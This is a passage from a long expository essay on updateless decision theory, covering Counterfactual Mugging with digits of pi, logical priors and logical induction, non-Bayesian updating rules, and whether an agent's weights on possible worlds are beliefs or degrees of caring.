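Nesov replied that Omega is working out what the agent would do if the digit were even, not predicting what it will do in reality. He illustrated this with the next digit, the 10,001st, which is 5. Suppose the agent's program contains the instruction to pay if that digit is odd. Omega copies the program, replaces the test for oddness with "false" and runs the copy. The copy does not pay, so the agent gets nothing.

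A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if an odd digit were even. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's code on the input "heads", but when the agent works out the digit itself, the result depends on which part of the code Omega edits. The commenter asked how Omega would work out what the agent would do if 1 were even. Nesov thought this case was harder but not different in kind. Everything the agent knows about the digit comes from one procedure, so Omega can edit that procedure's output, whereas the oddness of 1 affects almost everything the agent does.

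The objection disappears if Omega asks how the agent would respond to being told that the digit was even, because Omega can then run the unedited code on that message. Dai suggested another approach, in which the agent doesn't know whether it is the original program or Omega's edited copy. If its procedure returns "even", the cause might be the mathematics or Omega's edit. Such an agent would pay without needing to believe that a mathematical truth could have been otherwise. But UDT1 assumes that an agent knows its own source code, and this agent's uncertainty is about something other than how a known program runs.

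### Whether to learn from one's own calculations

Programmers who have not worked out the digit face the choice in the first row of the table, so they would want their AI to pay, even after it had proved that the digit was even. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that if an AI can bet on digits of pi, reflective consistency seems to require an unchanging "logical prior". (An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its way of making decisions.) With such a prior, the AI would have to keep paying even when the digit's parity was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

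This would treat mathematical uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about the coin. The post describes the logical prior as the programmers' arbitrary "logical degrees of caring". Nesov had similarly said that an updateless agent does not update on its own mathematical computations. On that view, Dai conceded too much by saying that the agent has mathematical beliefs, because the probabilities it uses to choose a policy would never change.

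The agent would still have a reason to do mathematics. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* calls for a theory under which the agent pays in the pi version of Counterfactual Mugging but calculates the digit if someone offers an ordinary bet on it. An agent with one fixed prior can do both. Suppose the agent gives each parity a probability of one half and can win $10 by naming the right one. The policy "calculate the digit, then name its parity" wins $10 whether the digit is even or odd, while naming a parity without calculating wins $5 on average. The policy uses the result of the calculation as it would use an observation.

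It is harder to say what a logical prior is a prior over, because one of the two cases is mathematically impossible and no consistent universe corresponds to it. The workshop notes suggest a distribution over inconsistent theories that the programmers had not yet recognised as inconsistent. A commenter under the earlier post thought it was a confusion to care about statements at all, because statements only describe the structures an agent might care about. Another thought that a logical prior was very likely right for someone deciding what kind of AI to write, but that Dai was asking the harder question of which decision theory he should follow himself.

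### Prices for unproved statements

Whichever side one takes, the agent needs probabilities for statements it has not yet proved, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, as it implies every mathematical truth. The laws of probability make a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it, so someone who obeys them and is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of the claim.

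Their solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner sets prices, and a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Traders are programs that buy and sell at those prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not, across all the assignments of truth and falsehood that the theorems so far allow. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days.

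*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same idea, calls this a weakening of the "no Dutch book" condition that Ramsey and others used to defend ordinary probability. That condition forbids any set of bets that is certain to lose. A logical inductor only has to avoid such sets when someone could find them with a reasonable amount of computation.

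This requirement has many consequences, because each kind of bad reasoning would give some trader a steady income. If the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy both and gain 10 cents without knowing what the sentence means. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price approaches a limit and that the limits obey the laws of probability. They also prove that if a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, often long before anyone could prove it. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

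Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the requirement, though it is far too slow to use and most of its guarantees concern only the long run. It is still evidence that uncertainty about mathematics can be real belief, with standards for doing it well. They point out that the method also works outside mathematics. Some of the shares could be in the pixels of a webcam image, so that a single market would learn about both arithmetic and the camera's surroundings. An agent with only mathematical beliefs would then be restricted in what it has beliefs about, but not in how it forms them.

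### What logical induction leaves unsolved

A logical inductor learns, and in the pi problem learning makes the agent refuse to pay. Once deduction shows that the digit is even, the price of "the digit is even" goes to $1 and paying looks worthless. *Universal Inductors*, written soon after the paper came out, proposed using logical induction to build a version of UDT that is updateless about logic too.

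*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, from December 2017, does this by having the agent use market prices from an early day to choose a policy for responding to later prices. If today is day n, the early day might be the logarithm of n, which is about day 14 when n is a million. On day 14 the market may still give each parity of the digit a probability of one half, so the agent chooses to pay and keeps to that policy on day one million. The early day is hard to choose. If it is too early, the prices are too inaccurate for choosing a good policy, and if it is too late, the prices already reveal the digit. Despite its title, the post expresses doubt that the method offers the kind of insight a real solution would.

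*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that was updateless about the wrong thing. The agent kept its uncertainty about which logical theory was true, and the paper concludes that this is not the same as keeping its uncertainty about computations. Theories of arithmetic can disagree about deep questions and still agree on every digit of pi, so an agent that is undecided between them may already be certain of the digit.

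An updateless agent also needs to know what would happen under policies it will not follow. Its code is definite, so it is a mathematical fact that S implements one particular policy, and "S implements f" is false for every other f. Garrabrant and colleagues list questions of this kind among their open problems. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic lets one derive anything from its falsehood. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to a disproved statement goes to zero, and its probabilities conditional on that statement are not guaranteed to be reasonable.

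One remedy is to make the agent take every action with some small probability, so that no action is ever ruled out. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a single random action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. Random actions can also mislead the agent. If it defects at random against an imitator and the imitator goes on cooperating, it may conclude that it could safely defect on purpose. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) avoids the question by assuming a method for handling such hypotheticals. Its agent chooses the strategy with the best average reward over a long series of decisions, so the paper's guarantees do not cover a one-time mugging.

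More recent work has not closed these gaps. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object that the main theories of rational choice assume agents can carry out every relevant computation, and they develop a theory without that assumption. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents using various versions of UDT would preserve their own properties over time, and describe their results as basic sketches. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

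The difficulty with unfollowed policies weakens the second step of Dai's argument. How a program actually runs is a mathematical fact, but how it would run if S returned a different value is a fact only once someone has specified what to change and what to keep. If the program simply calls S, one can replace the returned value and trace what follows. If it contains a predictor that reasons about S, or a digit that S calculates for itself, there may be several ways to make the change, and they can lead to different decisions. Some of what the agent needs to estimate may therefore not be a fact until its designers choose a rule for making the change.

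### Preferences over all of mathematics

Dai's third example extends the argument to all of mathematics. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that every mathematical structure exists physically, and he calls the collection of these structures the Level IV multiverse. An AI for such a multiverse would need preferences about all mathematical structures. Dai suggested representing these preferences with a ranking or a utility function over combinations of sentences in a formal set theory. The AI would then try to "optimize" all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about.

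He proposed this as the default setting for decision theory. One reason was that nobody can rule out Tegmark's hypothesis. The other was that people might care directly about mathematical structures, in which case it would not matter whether those structures exist physically.

The extension gives the fourth step of the argument more support. With a short list of programs, someone can object that one of them is the real universe and that the agent is ignoring the question of which one. That objection fails if all structures are equally real. But the extension also removes the list itself, which gave Dai's agent information about its surroundings. Programmers who list four worlds with ordinary weather have already excluded worlds with no weather. An agent that starts from the whole of mathematics has no such list, so any special attention it gives to worlds like ours must come from its utility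 function.

Dai acknowledged that it also makes both of his open problems as hard as they can be. The agent would need good judgment about every area of mathematics, and someone would have to translate ordinary human wishes into preferences about abstract structures. One LessWrong contributor expected this to bring all the problems of the philosophy of mathematics into ethics. Any consistent theory of sets with a definite list of axioms also leaves some sentences undecided, so the agent might care about matters that it could never settle by proof. Someone who thinks that only one universe exists can reply that other structures are just tools for reasoning about it, and that an agent has no more reason to improve them than to improve a fictional world such as Middle-earth.

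Dai's claim does not depend on Tegmark's hypothesis, because the fourth step requires only that the agent's preferences cover several worlds. The claim is easiest to defend for an agent that uses the general form of UDT and learns from its own calculations. When such an agent chooses a policy, it can revise only its probabilities about how its programs would run, given some rule for handling policies that it will not follow. If it is updateless about mathematics too, it cannot revise those either. In the prior-based form, the agent also assigns a probability to each world, so the claim holds only if those probabilities are not beliefs.

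## What observation changes in an updateless agent

When an updateless agent sees a dark sky, its prior, utility function and policy stay the same. Its new input, "dark sky", determines which entry of the policy it carries out. Nesov counted this input as the agent's belief and everything that stays fixed as its values.

The agent needs little else when it acts. A commenter under *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagined a programmer with enough time and computing power to write a table of the best output for every input S might receive. S then only has to return the entry for X. Such a program would not need a prior, a utility function or a mathematical intuition. It would still have empirical beliefs by Nesov's standard, because it would receive inputs, but it would not record how likely or how good anything is.

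### Whether an input can be a belief

Beliefs normally carry information about the world and guide what people do. They can be true or false, and people revise them when they get new evidence. An input has only some of these features.

In the umbrella example, the string "dark sky" carries information because S receives it in only two of the four world programs. The information a string carries therefore depends on the programs. In Counterfactual Mugging, Omega might predict the AI's answer by running a copy of S on "heads". S would then receive "heads" in the tails program as well, so receiving it would no longer show that the coin had landed heads. The information in what Nesov calls the agent's beliefs thus depends on the list of programs, which is built into the agent and never changes, and which he would count with its values.

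An input also guides action, but not by itself. Suppose a second agent has the same utilities as the woman with the umbrella, but gives the dark, rainy world a weight of 0.04 and the dark, dry world a weight of 0.36. On the input "dark sky", it leaves the umbrella at home, because leaving it scores 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 and taking it scores 0.40 × 6 = 2.4. The two agents act differently even though they have seen the same thing and dislike getting wet equally. Most people would say they disagree about whether a dark sky means rain. On Nesov's reading, they have the same belief and different values, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "belief".

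Another difficulty is that beliefs can be true or false. Someone who believes the sky is dark is mistaken if the sky is clear and the window is tinted. The agent's input is just a string, which is neither true nor false. Nesov described knowledge as the event that the agent has observed, which can be taken as the set of worlds in which S receives this string. An agent that has received the string cannot be wrong about being in one of those worlds, as long as its list includes the real one. To be wrong, it would have to conclude from the input that the sky is dark. An updateless agent doesn't need to draw that conclusion, because its policy already allows for worlds with tinted windows, according to their weights. In this respect its input is more like evidence than like a belief based on evidence.

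The input X contains all the agent's memories, so new evidence makes it longer. If the wind rises after the sky darkens, the agent moves from the policy's entry for "dark sky" to the entry for "dark sky, wind rising". It does not have to work out how much the wind should change its confidence in rain, because the calculation of the policy already covered that combination.

An observer may still find it natural to describe the agent as 60% confident of rain, because in many problems the agent acts exactly as if it had conditioned on what it saw.

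### When the agent acts as if it had updated

Suppose the agent's preferences are additively separable, with a weight p_w for each world w and a utility u(w, f) for what happens there under policy f. The value of the policy is

EU(f) = the sum, over all worlds w, of p_w × u(w, f).

We now look for the best output for one input, x, while keeping every other entry in the policy the same. We assume that what happens in each world depends only on the entries for inputs the agent receives in that world, and that the agent's output for x cannot affect whether it receives x.

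The sum then splits into two parts. In worlds where the agent never receives x, changing the entry for x changes nothing, so those worlds add the same amount whatever the entry is. The best output is therefore the one that maximises

the sum, over worlds where x occurs, of p_w × u(w, f).

Dividing the weighted sum of utilities over the worlds where x occurs by the total weight of those worlds gives the expected utility conditional on x. If the total weight is positive, dividing by it doesn't change which output ranks first, so the updateless agent chooses the same output as an agent that had conditioned on x. If the total weight is zero, conditioning is undefined and the updateless agent has no preference about which output its policy assigns to x.

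This result concerns one entry at a time. If the agent receives only one input in each world, choosing the best entry for each input separately also gives the best policy. If it receives several inputs in the same world, the value of one entry may depend on the others, so the agent may need to choose them together.

Dai's urn of five red and five white balls is a good test because the AI receives ten inputs in each world. All possible orders of the balls have equal weight, and half of them begin with a red ball, so the AI's best first prediction for red is 1/2. After seeing a red ball, the AI states a probability q that the next ball is also red.

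| First ball | Second ball | Number of orders | Score for the second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | 806,400 | log q |
| Red | White | 1,008,000 | log(1 − q) |
| White | Either colour | 1,814,400 | Does not depend on q |

The total is highest when 806,400/q equals 1,008,000/(1 − q), which gives q = 4/9, the same value that conditioning gives. The AI never has to drop the orders that begin with a white ball, because they don't affect the comparison.

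In Dai's sample run the predictions continue, and once all five red balls are gone, the AI gives red a probability of zero. Its final score is about −7.98, using logarithms to base 2. The best policy gets this score for every order, because there are 252 equally likely sequences of colours and the probabilities it states always multiply to 1/252. An AI that stated 1/2 every time would score −10, and the improvement over that comes entirely from giving different outputs for different inputs.

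The example also helps to separate inputs from beliefs. Before the last draw, the AI could have seen any of 671 different sequences of colours, including the empty one, and its policy needs an entry for each. The best prediction depends only on how many balls of each colour are left, and there are 35 possible combinations. "Red, white" and "white, red" are different inputs, but the best prediction after either is 1/2. If the AI has a belief about the urn, it is something these two inputs share, and one needs the weights on the orders to see that they share it.

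A small change to the game makes the AI's answer differ from the conditional probability. Suppose that when the first ball is white, the program skips the second question and uses the prediction S would have given after a red ball. The next ball is red in 4/9 of the orders that begin with red and in 5/9 of those that begin with white. The same prediction is now scored in both groups, and the best one is 1/2. The AI therefore states 1/2 after seeing a red ball, although it could easily prove that red comes next in only 4/9 of the orders consistent with what it has seen. It doesn't report the conditional probability because its answer also affects scores in orders that the observation has excluded.

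Counterfactual Mugging violates the same condition. The AI's utility is a sum over the two programs, but its balance after tails depends on its output for "heads". If Omega predicts by studying the code, the AI does not receive that input in the tails program. If Omega instead predicts by running S on "heads", the input occurs in both programs, so conditioning on it would rule out neither. Even an agent that conditioned would then pay, provided it cared about the final balance in a program where it was only the copy Omega ran.

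XOR Blackmail violates the condition about receiving the input, because the owner's response to the letter affects whether the letter comes. The agent that wants different fruits in different worlds lacks separable preferences, because whether it should take an apple after seeing heads depends on what its policy prescribes after tails.

### Why ordinary agents condition

Economists justify conditioning with a theorem that Epstein (2005) states roughly in *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating*. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility whenever she has to choose, and her preferences do not depend on parts of the decision tree that can no longer be reached. Then her later preferences will agree with her earlier plans if and only if she keeps the same utility function and gets her new beliefs by conditioning her original prior.

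The woman who planned to take an umbrella if the sky was dark shows why. If she saw the dark sky and put the chance of rain at 25%, leaving the umbrella would be worth 7.5 and taking it 6, so she would abandon her plan. Any chance above 40% would preserve this plan, but only 60% would preserve every plan she might have made for choices with different stakes. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call this kind of consistency the "primary justification" for Bayesian updating.

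Epstein's paper describes an investor who does not update this way. She thinks in advance that a certain piece of bad news would justify moving from shares to a mixture of shares and bonds, but she knows that when the news comes, she will exaggerate its importance and feel tempted to sell all her shares. She would pay an investment manager to keep her to the mixture. In Epstein's account, she responds to the news by retroactively changing her prior and then conditioning the new one. An ordinary agent conditions its original prior, while an updateless agent neither revises its prior nor conditions it.

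The theorem requires a single utility function throughout. Without that requirement, one could describe conditioning as a change of values. When the woman sees the dark sky, one could say that she still thinks rain is 30% likely, but that outcomes in the rain now matter twice as much to her and outcomes in dry weather four-sevenths as much. Taking the umbrella is then worth (0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 3.43) = 6, and leaving it is worth 0.7 × 5.71 = 4. These are the same expected utilities as before, when her confidence in rain rose to 60% and her utilities stayed the same.

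Commenters under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* had a similar disagreement about a dog that barks, gets hurt and then barks less. One thought the dog had come to value barking less. Another replied that the dog values freedom from pain as much as before and has only learned that barking leads to pain. The second commenter argued that any analysis in which an animal's values change frequently separates values from beliefs incorrectly.

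Nesov's claim that values do not update follows the same convention, which has a practical advantage for agents that update. Another commenter noted that someone who represents preferences with two probability functions has to condition both, while someone who uses a probability and a utility has to condition only the probability. An updateless agent conditions neither, so it doesn't get this benefit from separating probability and utility.

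UDT drops the assumption that preferences ignore branches that can no longer happen, so an updateless agent can keep to its plan in Counterfactual Mugging. The theorem does not imply that the agent should condition there, even though the agent maximises expected utility and keeps the same utility function. The theorem applies only to decision trees in which a choice made after heads can only affect what happens after heads, and Omega's prediction lets a choice on one branch affect the other.

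### Indifference instead of disbelief

The LessWrong contributor Benja Fallenstein considered a way of getting the effects of conditioning without ruling out any worlds, called pseudo-Bayesian decision theory. The agent keeps its prior but stops caring about worlds in which it does not exist as a conscious observer with its present observation, counting their utility as zero.

If the agent's policy cannot affect where it exists, this gives the same choices as conditioning. In the derivation above, the excluded worlds added the same amount to every option, and now they add zero. We can therefore describe the woman who sees a dark sky as no longer believing in the clear-sky worlds or as no longer caring about them, and we can't tell from her decision about the umbrella which description is correct.

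Fallenstein tested the theory on a problem in which the agent's policy affects where it exists. Here is a version with a milder penalty. Omega wakes someone in the year 2100 and may hand her a button. Pressing it lowers her utility by 1. She gets the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she would not. Flourishing is worth 1,000 to her and extinction 0. Each outcome had a 50% chance, and Omega's prediction is right 99% of the time.

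| How she evaluates a policy | Press | Do not press |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all worlds | 499.5 | 500 |
| Average after conditioning on having the button | 989 | 10 |
| Average with all other worlds counted as zero | 494.5 | 5 |

An updateless agent does not press, because pressing leaves her worse off and has no effect on humanity. An agent who calculates how likely each world would be under each policy, given that she has the button, presses because if she is someone who presses, having the button is strong evidence that humanity has flourished. The pseudo-Bayesian agent also presses, because her policy changes which worlds she counts. Fallenstein thought pressing was clearly the wrong answer and rejected both theories that recommend it.

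The pseudo-Bayesian theory also makes decisions depend on the zero point of the utility scale, which should be arbitrary. Suppose Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a button, and the resulting world is worth 5. Pressing scores 5 and not pressing scores 0. Subtracting 10 from every utility should not change the decision, but pressing then scores −5 while not pressing still scores 0.

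Someone might really be indifferent to every world in which she is not there to make the observation. Fallenstein answered that this indifference is part of her utility function, and that an updateless agent with that utility function should press the button. The theory would then be UDT with unusual preferences rather than an alternative to UDT.

In a comment, Dai suggested a compromise in which an agent cares less about worlds where it does not exist but does not ignore them. Suppose the coin is fair, Omega predicts perfectly, and the agent counts a gain in the tails world at a fraction c of its usual value. It will pay $100 after heads to win $10,000 after tails if c is more than 1%. If the prize is only $101, a fully updateless agent still pays, but this one pays only if c is more than about 99%.

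Dai also suggested dividing the utility function into an updateless part that concerns other people and a selfish part that changes as the agent makes observations. He considered these options because he found it hard to reconcile selfish values with being fully updateless. In a later comment under the LessWrong post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he was still undecided about whether people should freeze their selfish values, rewind them or keep a decision theory that seems irrational. If the utility function were divided this way, observations would change some of what the agent wants, so Nesov's rule that values do not update would no longer hold.

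### Updates that depend on what was at stake

Other theories keep the idea that observation changes beliefs but let the new beliefs depend on the agent's preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff illustrate this with an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. It contains 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, because they know the chance of black. But if yellow also wins with either bet, they would rather bet on red, because they know that 80 balls are red or yellow.

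No single prior can explain both choices. A common explanation is that people use a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected value in that set. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, every prior gives black a probability of 1/3, and the probability of red ranges from 1/4 to 5/12. By this rule, a bet on black alone is worth 1/3 and a bet on red alone is worth 1/4. If both bets also pay out on yellow, the bet on black is worth 7/12 and the bet on red is worth 2/3.

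Now suppose that someone draws a ball and reveals whether it is yellow before the agent chooses between black and red. If the ball is yellow, her choice makes no difference, so she plans to choose black when yellow pays nothing and red when yellow pays 1. If the ball is not yellow and she conditions every prior in her set on that fact, the probability of black ranges from 4/9 to 4/7, and the probability of red from 3/7 to 5/9. Black has the better worst case, so she chooses black whatever yellow would have paid. When yellow would have paid 1, this goes against her plan to choose red.

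Hanany and Klibanoff let her condition only some of her priors, chosen so that her plan remains the best option.

| Payment for a yellow ball | Planned choice if not yellow | Largest set of new probabilities for black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | 1/2 to 4/7 |
| 1 | Red | 4/9 to 1/2 |

In both cases she started with the same priors, learned that the ball was not yellow, and had the same bets left. Her new beliefs still differ between the cases because a yellow ball would have paid a different amount in each.

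She could avoid the difference here by settling on 1/2 in both cases, but this would not always work. Suppose a third option pays 19/36 if the ball is black or red, and the same as before if it is yellow. Her original plans are still best, but to keep to them she now needs probabilities for black of at least 19/36 when yellow pays nothing and at most 17/36 when yellow pays 1. No set of probabilities can meet both requirements. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that for agents of this kind, no rule for updating a set of priors can always preserve plans without depending on which options were available. For agents with a single prior and ordinary expected utility, conditioning always preserves plans, whichever options were available.

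Hanany and Klibanoff extended their approach in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2009) to other ways of choosing under uncertain probabilities, including some based on regret. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom gave algorithms for such updates in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011).

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a related method as part of infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy discussed on the podcast AXRP (2021). The framework is for agents whose hypotheses may not include an exact description of their environment, and for environments that can simulate what the agent will do. An infra-Bayesian agent also judges its options by their worst case, but when it updates, it explicitly accounts for what it would have received had the observation been different.

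Let h(f, g) be the worst-case expected utility of getting f if some event happens and g if it does not, with all utilities between 0 and 1. After the event happens, the value of f becomes

[h(f, g) − h(0, g)] / [h(1, g) − h(0, g)].

In Ellsberg's urn, the observed event is that the ball is not yellow, and g is what a yellow ball pays. When yellow pays nothing, the updated values are 4/7 for betting on black and 3/7 for betting on red, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. When yellow pays 1, the values are 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red, so it bets on red, again as planned.

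The formula's denominator takes the place of the event's probability. It is 7/12 when yellow pays nothing and 3/4 when yellow pays 1, although the urn is the same. It measures the difference between the best and worst outcomes for the agent within the event, given what the agent would get if the event did not occur. If the agent has only one prior, the terms involving g cancel and the denominator is the probability of the event, so the formula gives ordinary conditioning.

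Infra-Bayesian agents can also carry forward the value of branches they have ruled out. In the umbrella example, such an agent would keep the original weights of 0.24 and 0.16 for the two dark-sky worlds, along with a separate 5.4 for the expected utility of going without an umbrella under a clear sky. Taking the umbrella adds 2.4, for a total of 7.8, the value of the best policy before she looked. The extra number doesn't affect her choice if she has ordinary preferences, but it can if she has a set of priors, because which prior gives the worst case depends on what happens in all the branches.

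An updateless agent with Ellsberg preferences would not need either method. It would compare its policies using the original set of priors, choose "red if not yellow" when yellow pays 1, and follow that policy after learning that the ball was not yellow. Hanany and Klibanoff note that one can see their update rules as rationalising earlier plans, since the rules select beliefs that support what the agent has already chosen. An agent that simply carries out its policy would not use those beliefs to choose red, though they would justify the choice afterwards.

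## Whether weights on worlds are beliefs or degrees of caring

An agent that never conditions always uses the same weights on worlds. Nesov counted these weights among the agent's values because they stay fixed, but that does not settle what a weight of 0.24 on a dark, rainy world measures. Dai listed four interpretations that he had considered or held in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009).

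| Which possible worlds are real | What a weight measures | Dai's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How likely that world is to be the real one | It seems arbitrary which world gets to be real, and most possible worlds have no life in them |
| All of them | How likely I am to be in that world | Before I observe anything, no world seems likelier than another, yet the weights cannot all be equal |
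| All of them, but some more than others | How real that world is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All of them | How much I care about that world | It seems arbitrary which worlds I care about |

The weights cannot all be equal because there may be infinitely many worlds. If there is one world for every whole number, equal weights add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive. One commenter suggested spreading the weight evenly, as one can over the points of a line segment. Another replied that stretching the segment changes which spread counts as even, so someone would first have to choose how to arrange the worlds.

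Dai thought all four interpretations had a problem with arbitrariness. A prior is supposed to express total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. His example was the universal distribution, which treats the history of the world as the output of a computer fed with random bits and so favours histories that short programs can produce. But a program's length depends on the programming language. Matolcsi (2026) points out in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that in some language "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program. One possible answer is that people are not totally ignorant at birth, because evolution has built useful information into their genes. Dai replied that if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, it must have had a prior too, which raises the same question.

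Arbitrariness is a serious fault in a belief but normal in a value, since nobody needs a reason to like apples more than oranges. Dai therefore leaned towards the fourth interpretation, the caring measure, which also fit his view that conditioning is only an approximation to UDT. He also described this interpretation less flatteringly, as adding one more hard problem to those labelled "values", where it may never be solved.

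When weights are read as degrees of caring, a world's weight is how much any difference within it counts, while utility is how good each outcome there would be. One commenter objected that a person who cares about living until tomorrow does not give zero probability to dying, and that if she did, she would happily step in front of a bus. But the weights apply to worlds rather than outcomes. Someone who wants to stay alive gives plenty of weight to worlds where a bus is coming, because looking both ways makes a difference there.

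Another commenter asked about an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the heads worlds. She is surely certain that the coin in her own world landed tails, but her weight on tails is still one half, so that weight cannot be her certainty. In an updateless agent, the certainty could only be the input "tails". The caring measure is therefore an interpretation of the prior and does not describe the agent's state of knowledge, the part that Nesov called belief.

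Dai thought the interpretation mattered because it affects where one looks for the right prior. One looks for rules of good reasoning if the weights are beliefs, and turns to moral philosophy if they measure concern. Moral philosophers do give arguments about what to want, but these are usually weaker than arguments about how to reason.

### Branches that all happen

On the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement with two possible results produces both, each in its own branch of the universe. The person who makes the measurement has a successor in each branch. The theory also gives each branch a number, its squared amplitude, which physicists normally treat as the probability of that result under the Born rule. If both results are certain to happen, it is unclear what the number is a probability of.

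Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that a branch's weight is how much a rational person should care about her successor in that branch. Before a measurement, someone who knows the physics has nothing to be uncertain about, because she will see both "up" and "down", in different branches. But she still has decisions to make. In Greaves's example, she can sign a form before the measurement. If she signs, her successor in the "up" branch has to eat olives, which she hates, and her successor in the "down" branch gets chocolate. If she does not sign, nobody gets anything. Suppose olives are worth −1 to her and chocolate 1, and the "down" branch has 70% of the weight. Signing is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so she signs. The arithmetic is the same as for a gamble, but on Greaves's account she is dividing her concern between two people who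 will both exist.

Greaves rejects caring equally about every branch, even though all branches are equally real, because there is no definite number of them. Slightly different ways of dividing up the universe give very different counts but barely change the total weight of the branches with a given result. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove that rationality requires the Born weights. Greaves thinks their proof depends on an assumption that is hard to justify once there is no uncertainty, and that one can accept the weights as a basic principle instead. She compares this to caring about your own future, which also seems to have no deeper justification.

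In *Probability in the Everett World* (2006), Price asks what could make one pattern of concern the correct one. He imagines a Heretic who faces a measurement with equal Born weights but cares one-third about "up" and two-thirds about "down". In a universe with a single history, a long run of results would count against her. After 100 such measurements, the branches with 40 or fewer "up" results have about 3% of the total weight by the Born rule and about 93% by hers. But in Everett's universe all of these branches exist, whatever the weights. An observer who counts 50 "up" results has learned which branch she is in, and the Heretic was just as certain as anyone that such a branch would exist.

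Greaves argues that people who care in proportion to the Born weights should treat experimental results as evidence in the usual way, which would let experiments favour one set of weights. Price replies that her argument relies on how such people would bet, so it assumes that they already have weights for making decisions.

The objection is more damaging to Greaves than to Dai. She needs one set of weights to be right, because otherwise experiments would not support quantum mechanics as she understands it. Dai chose the caring measure because it does not require any one set of weights to be right. But he has less basis for choosing weights than Greaves does, because hers come from a quantity in the physics and no such quantity ranks worlds that have different laws.

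### Caring about simple worlds

Garrabrant has defended a caring measure that covers every mathematically possible universe. He thinks there is no fact about how real each one is, and he cares more about those with simple laws. Someone with these preferences could hope that the creatures in a simple world live happily even if nobody ever simulates it.

The LessWrong contributor Daniel Kokotajlo suspected that Garrabrant would once have called this "physics racism". Garrabrant said in the comments on *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (Benya, 2014), a reply to his view, that he was trying to treat all universes equally. Because there are infinitely many, he had to pick some measure, and weighting by simplicity seemed the closest he could get to equal treatment. Such a weighting follows from representing universes as endless strings of zeros and ones and counting every string equally. A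 set of laws that takes 10 bits to write begins one string in 1,024, and a set that takes 20 bits begins about one in a million. Caring equally about every string therefore gives the simpler laws about a thousand times as much weight.

Benya pointed out that if all possible worlds exist equally, most of those that look simple from the inside are complicated worlds that have looked simple so far. People who care mainly about the truly simple worlds should still act as if their own were simple, even though most people who reason this way live in complicated ones. We usually expect a good probability to guide action and to be a fair estimate of the truth, but on this view it only has to guide action.

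Kokotajlo's main objection was that one could rescue any theory by choosing suitable values. Suppose the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere. A man who believes in a teapot orbiting between Mars and Jupiter could say that he cares most about the copies of himself whose solar systems contain one. Kokotajlo also imagined two groups who measure simplicity differently and so expect different results from a giant particle collider. The group whose prediction failed could deny having made one, and say that it had merely found itself in a more complicated world than the ones it cared about most. The dispute would then be ethical, and no experiment would affect it.

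Garrabrant agreed that nothing objectively separates his position from the teapot believer's. He compared his position to his view that killing is wrong. He does not think killing would become acceptable if he changed his mind about it, and he likewise does not think simple worlds would become less important if he changed his mind about them.

In the same discussion, Dai doubted that people do or should weight worlds by simplicity. The usual defence of the universal distribution is that it cannot differ too much from the right prior if that prior is computable, so an agent that conditions on enough observations eventually predicts correctly. This defence fails for an updateless agent, which does not condition on its observations. If its prior gives some world a thousand times too much weight, it uses that excess weight whenever it chooses a policy. Dai thought that an agent using the universal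 distribution might look fairly reasonable to us while having the wrong values. He wanted a better account of what it means for people to have values before trying to say how they divide their concern between worlds.

Another LessWrong contributor had proposed in 2010 that an updateless agent's weights need not express concern at all. On this interpretation, the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether it does what its built-in formula ranks highest there. It resembles a person who keeps a moral rule whatever the consequences. If the coin lands heads, the agent pays Omega $100, believes that the tails world does not exist, and is satisfied because it did the right thing. Commenters pointed out that one could describe any agent this way, including one that always takes the first option it hears. The description is consistent, but someone still had to choose the weights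 in the formula, and the description gives no reason for choosing one set over another.

### Asking for the bet instead

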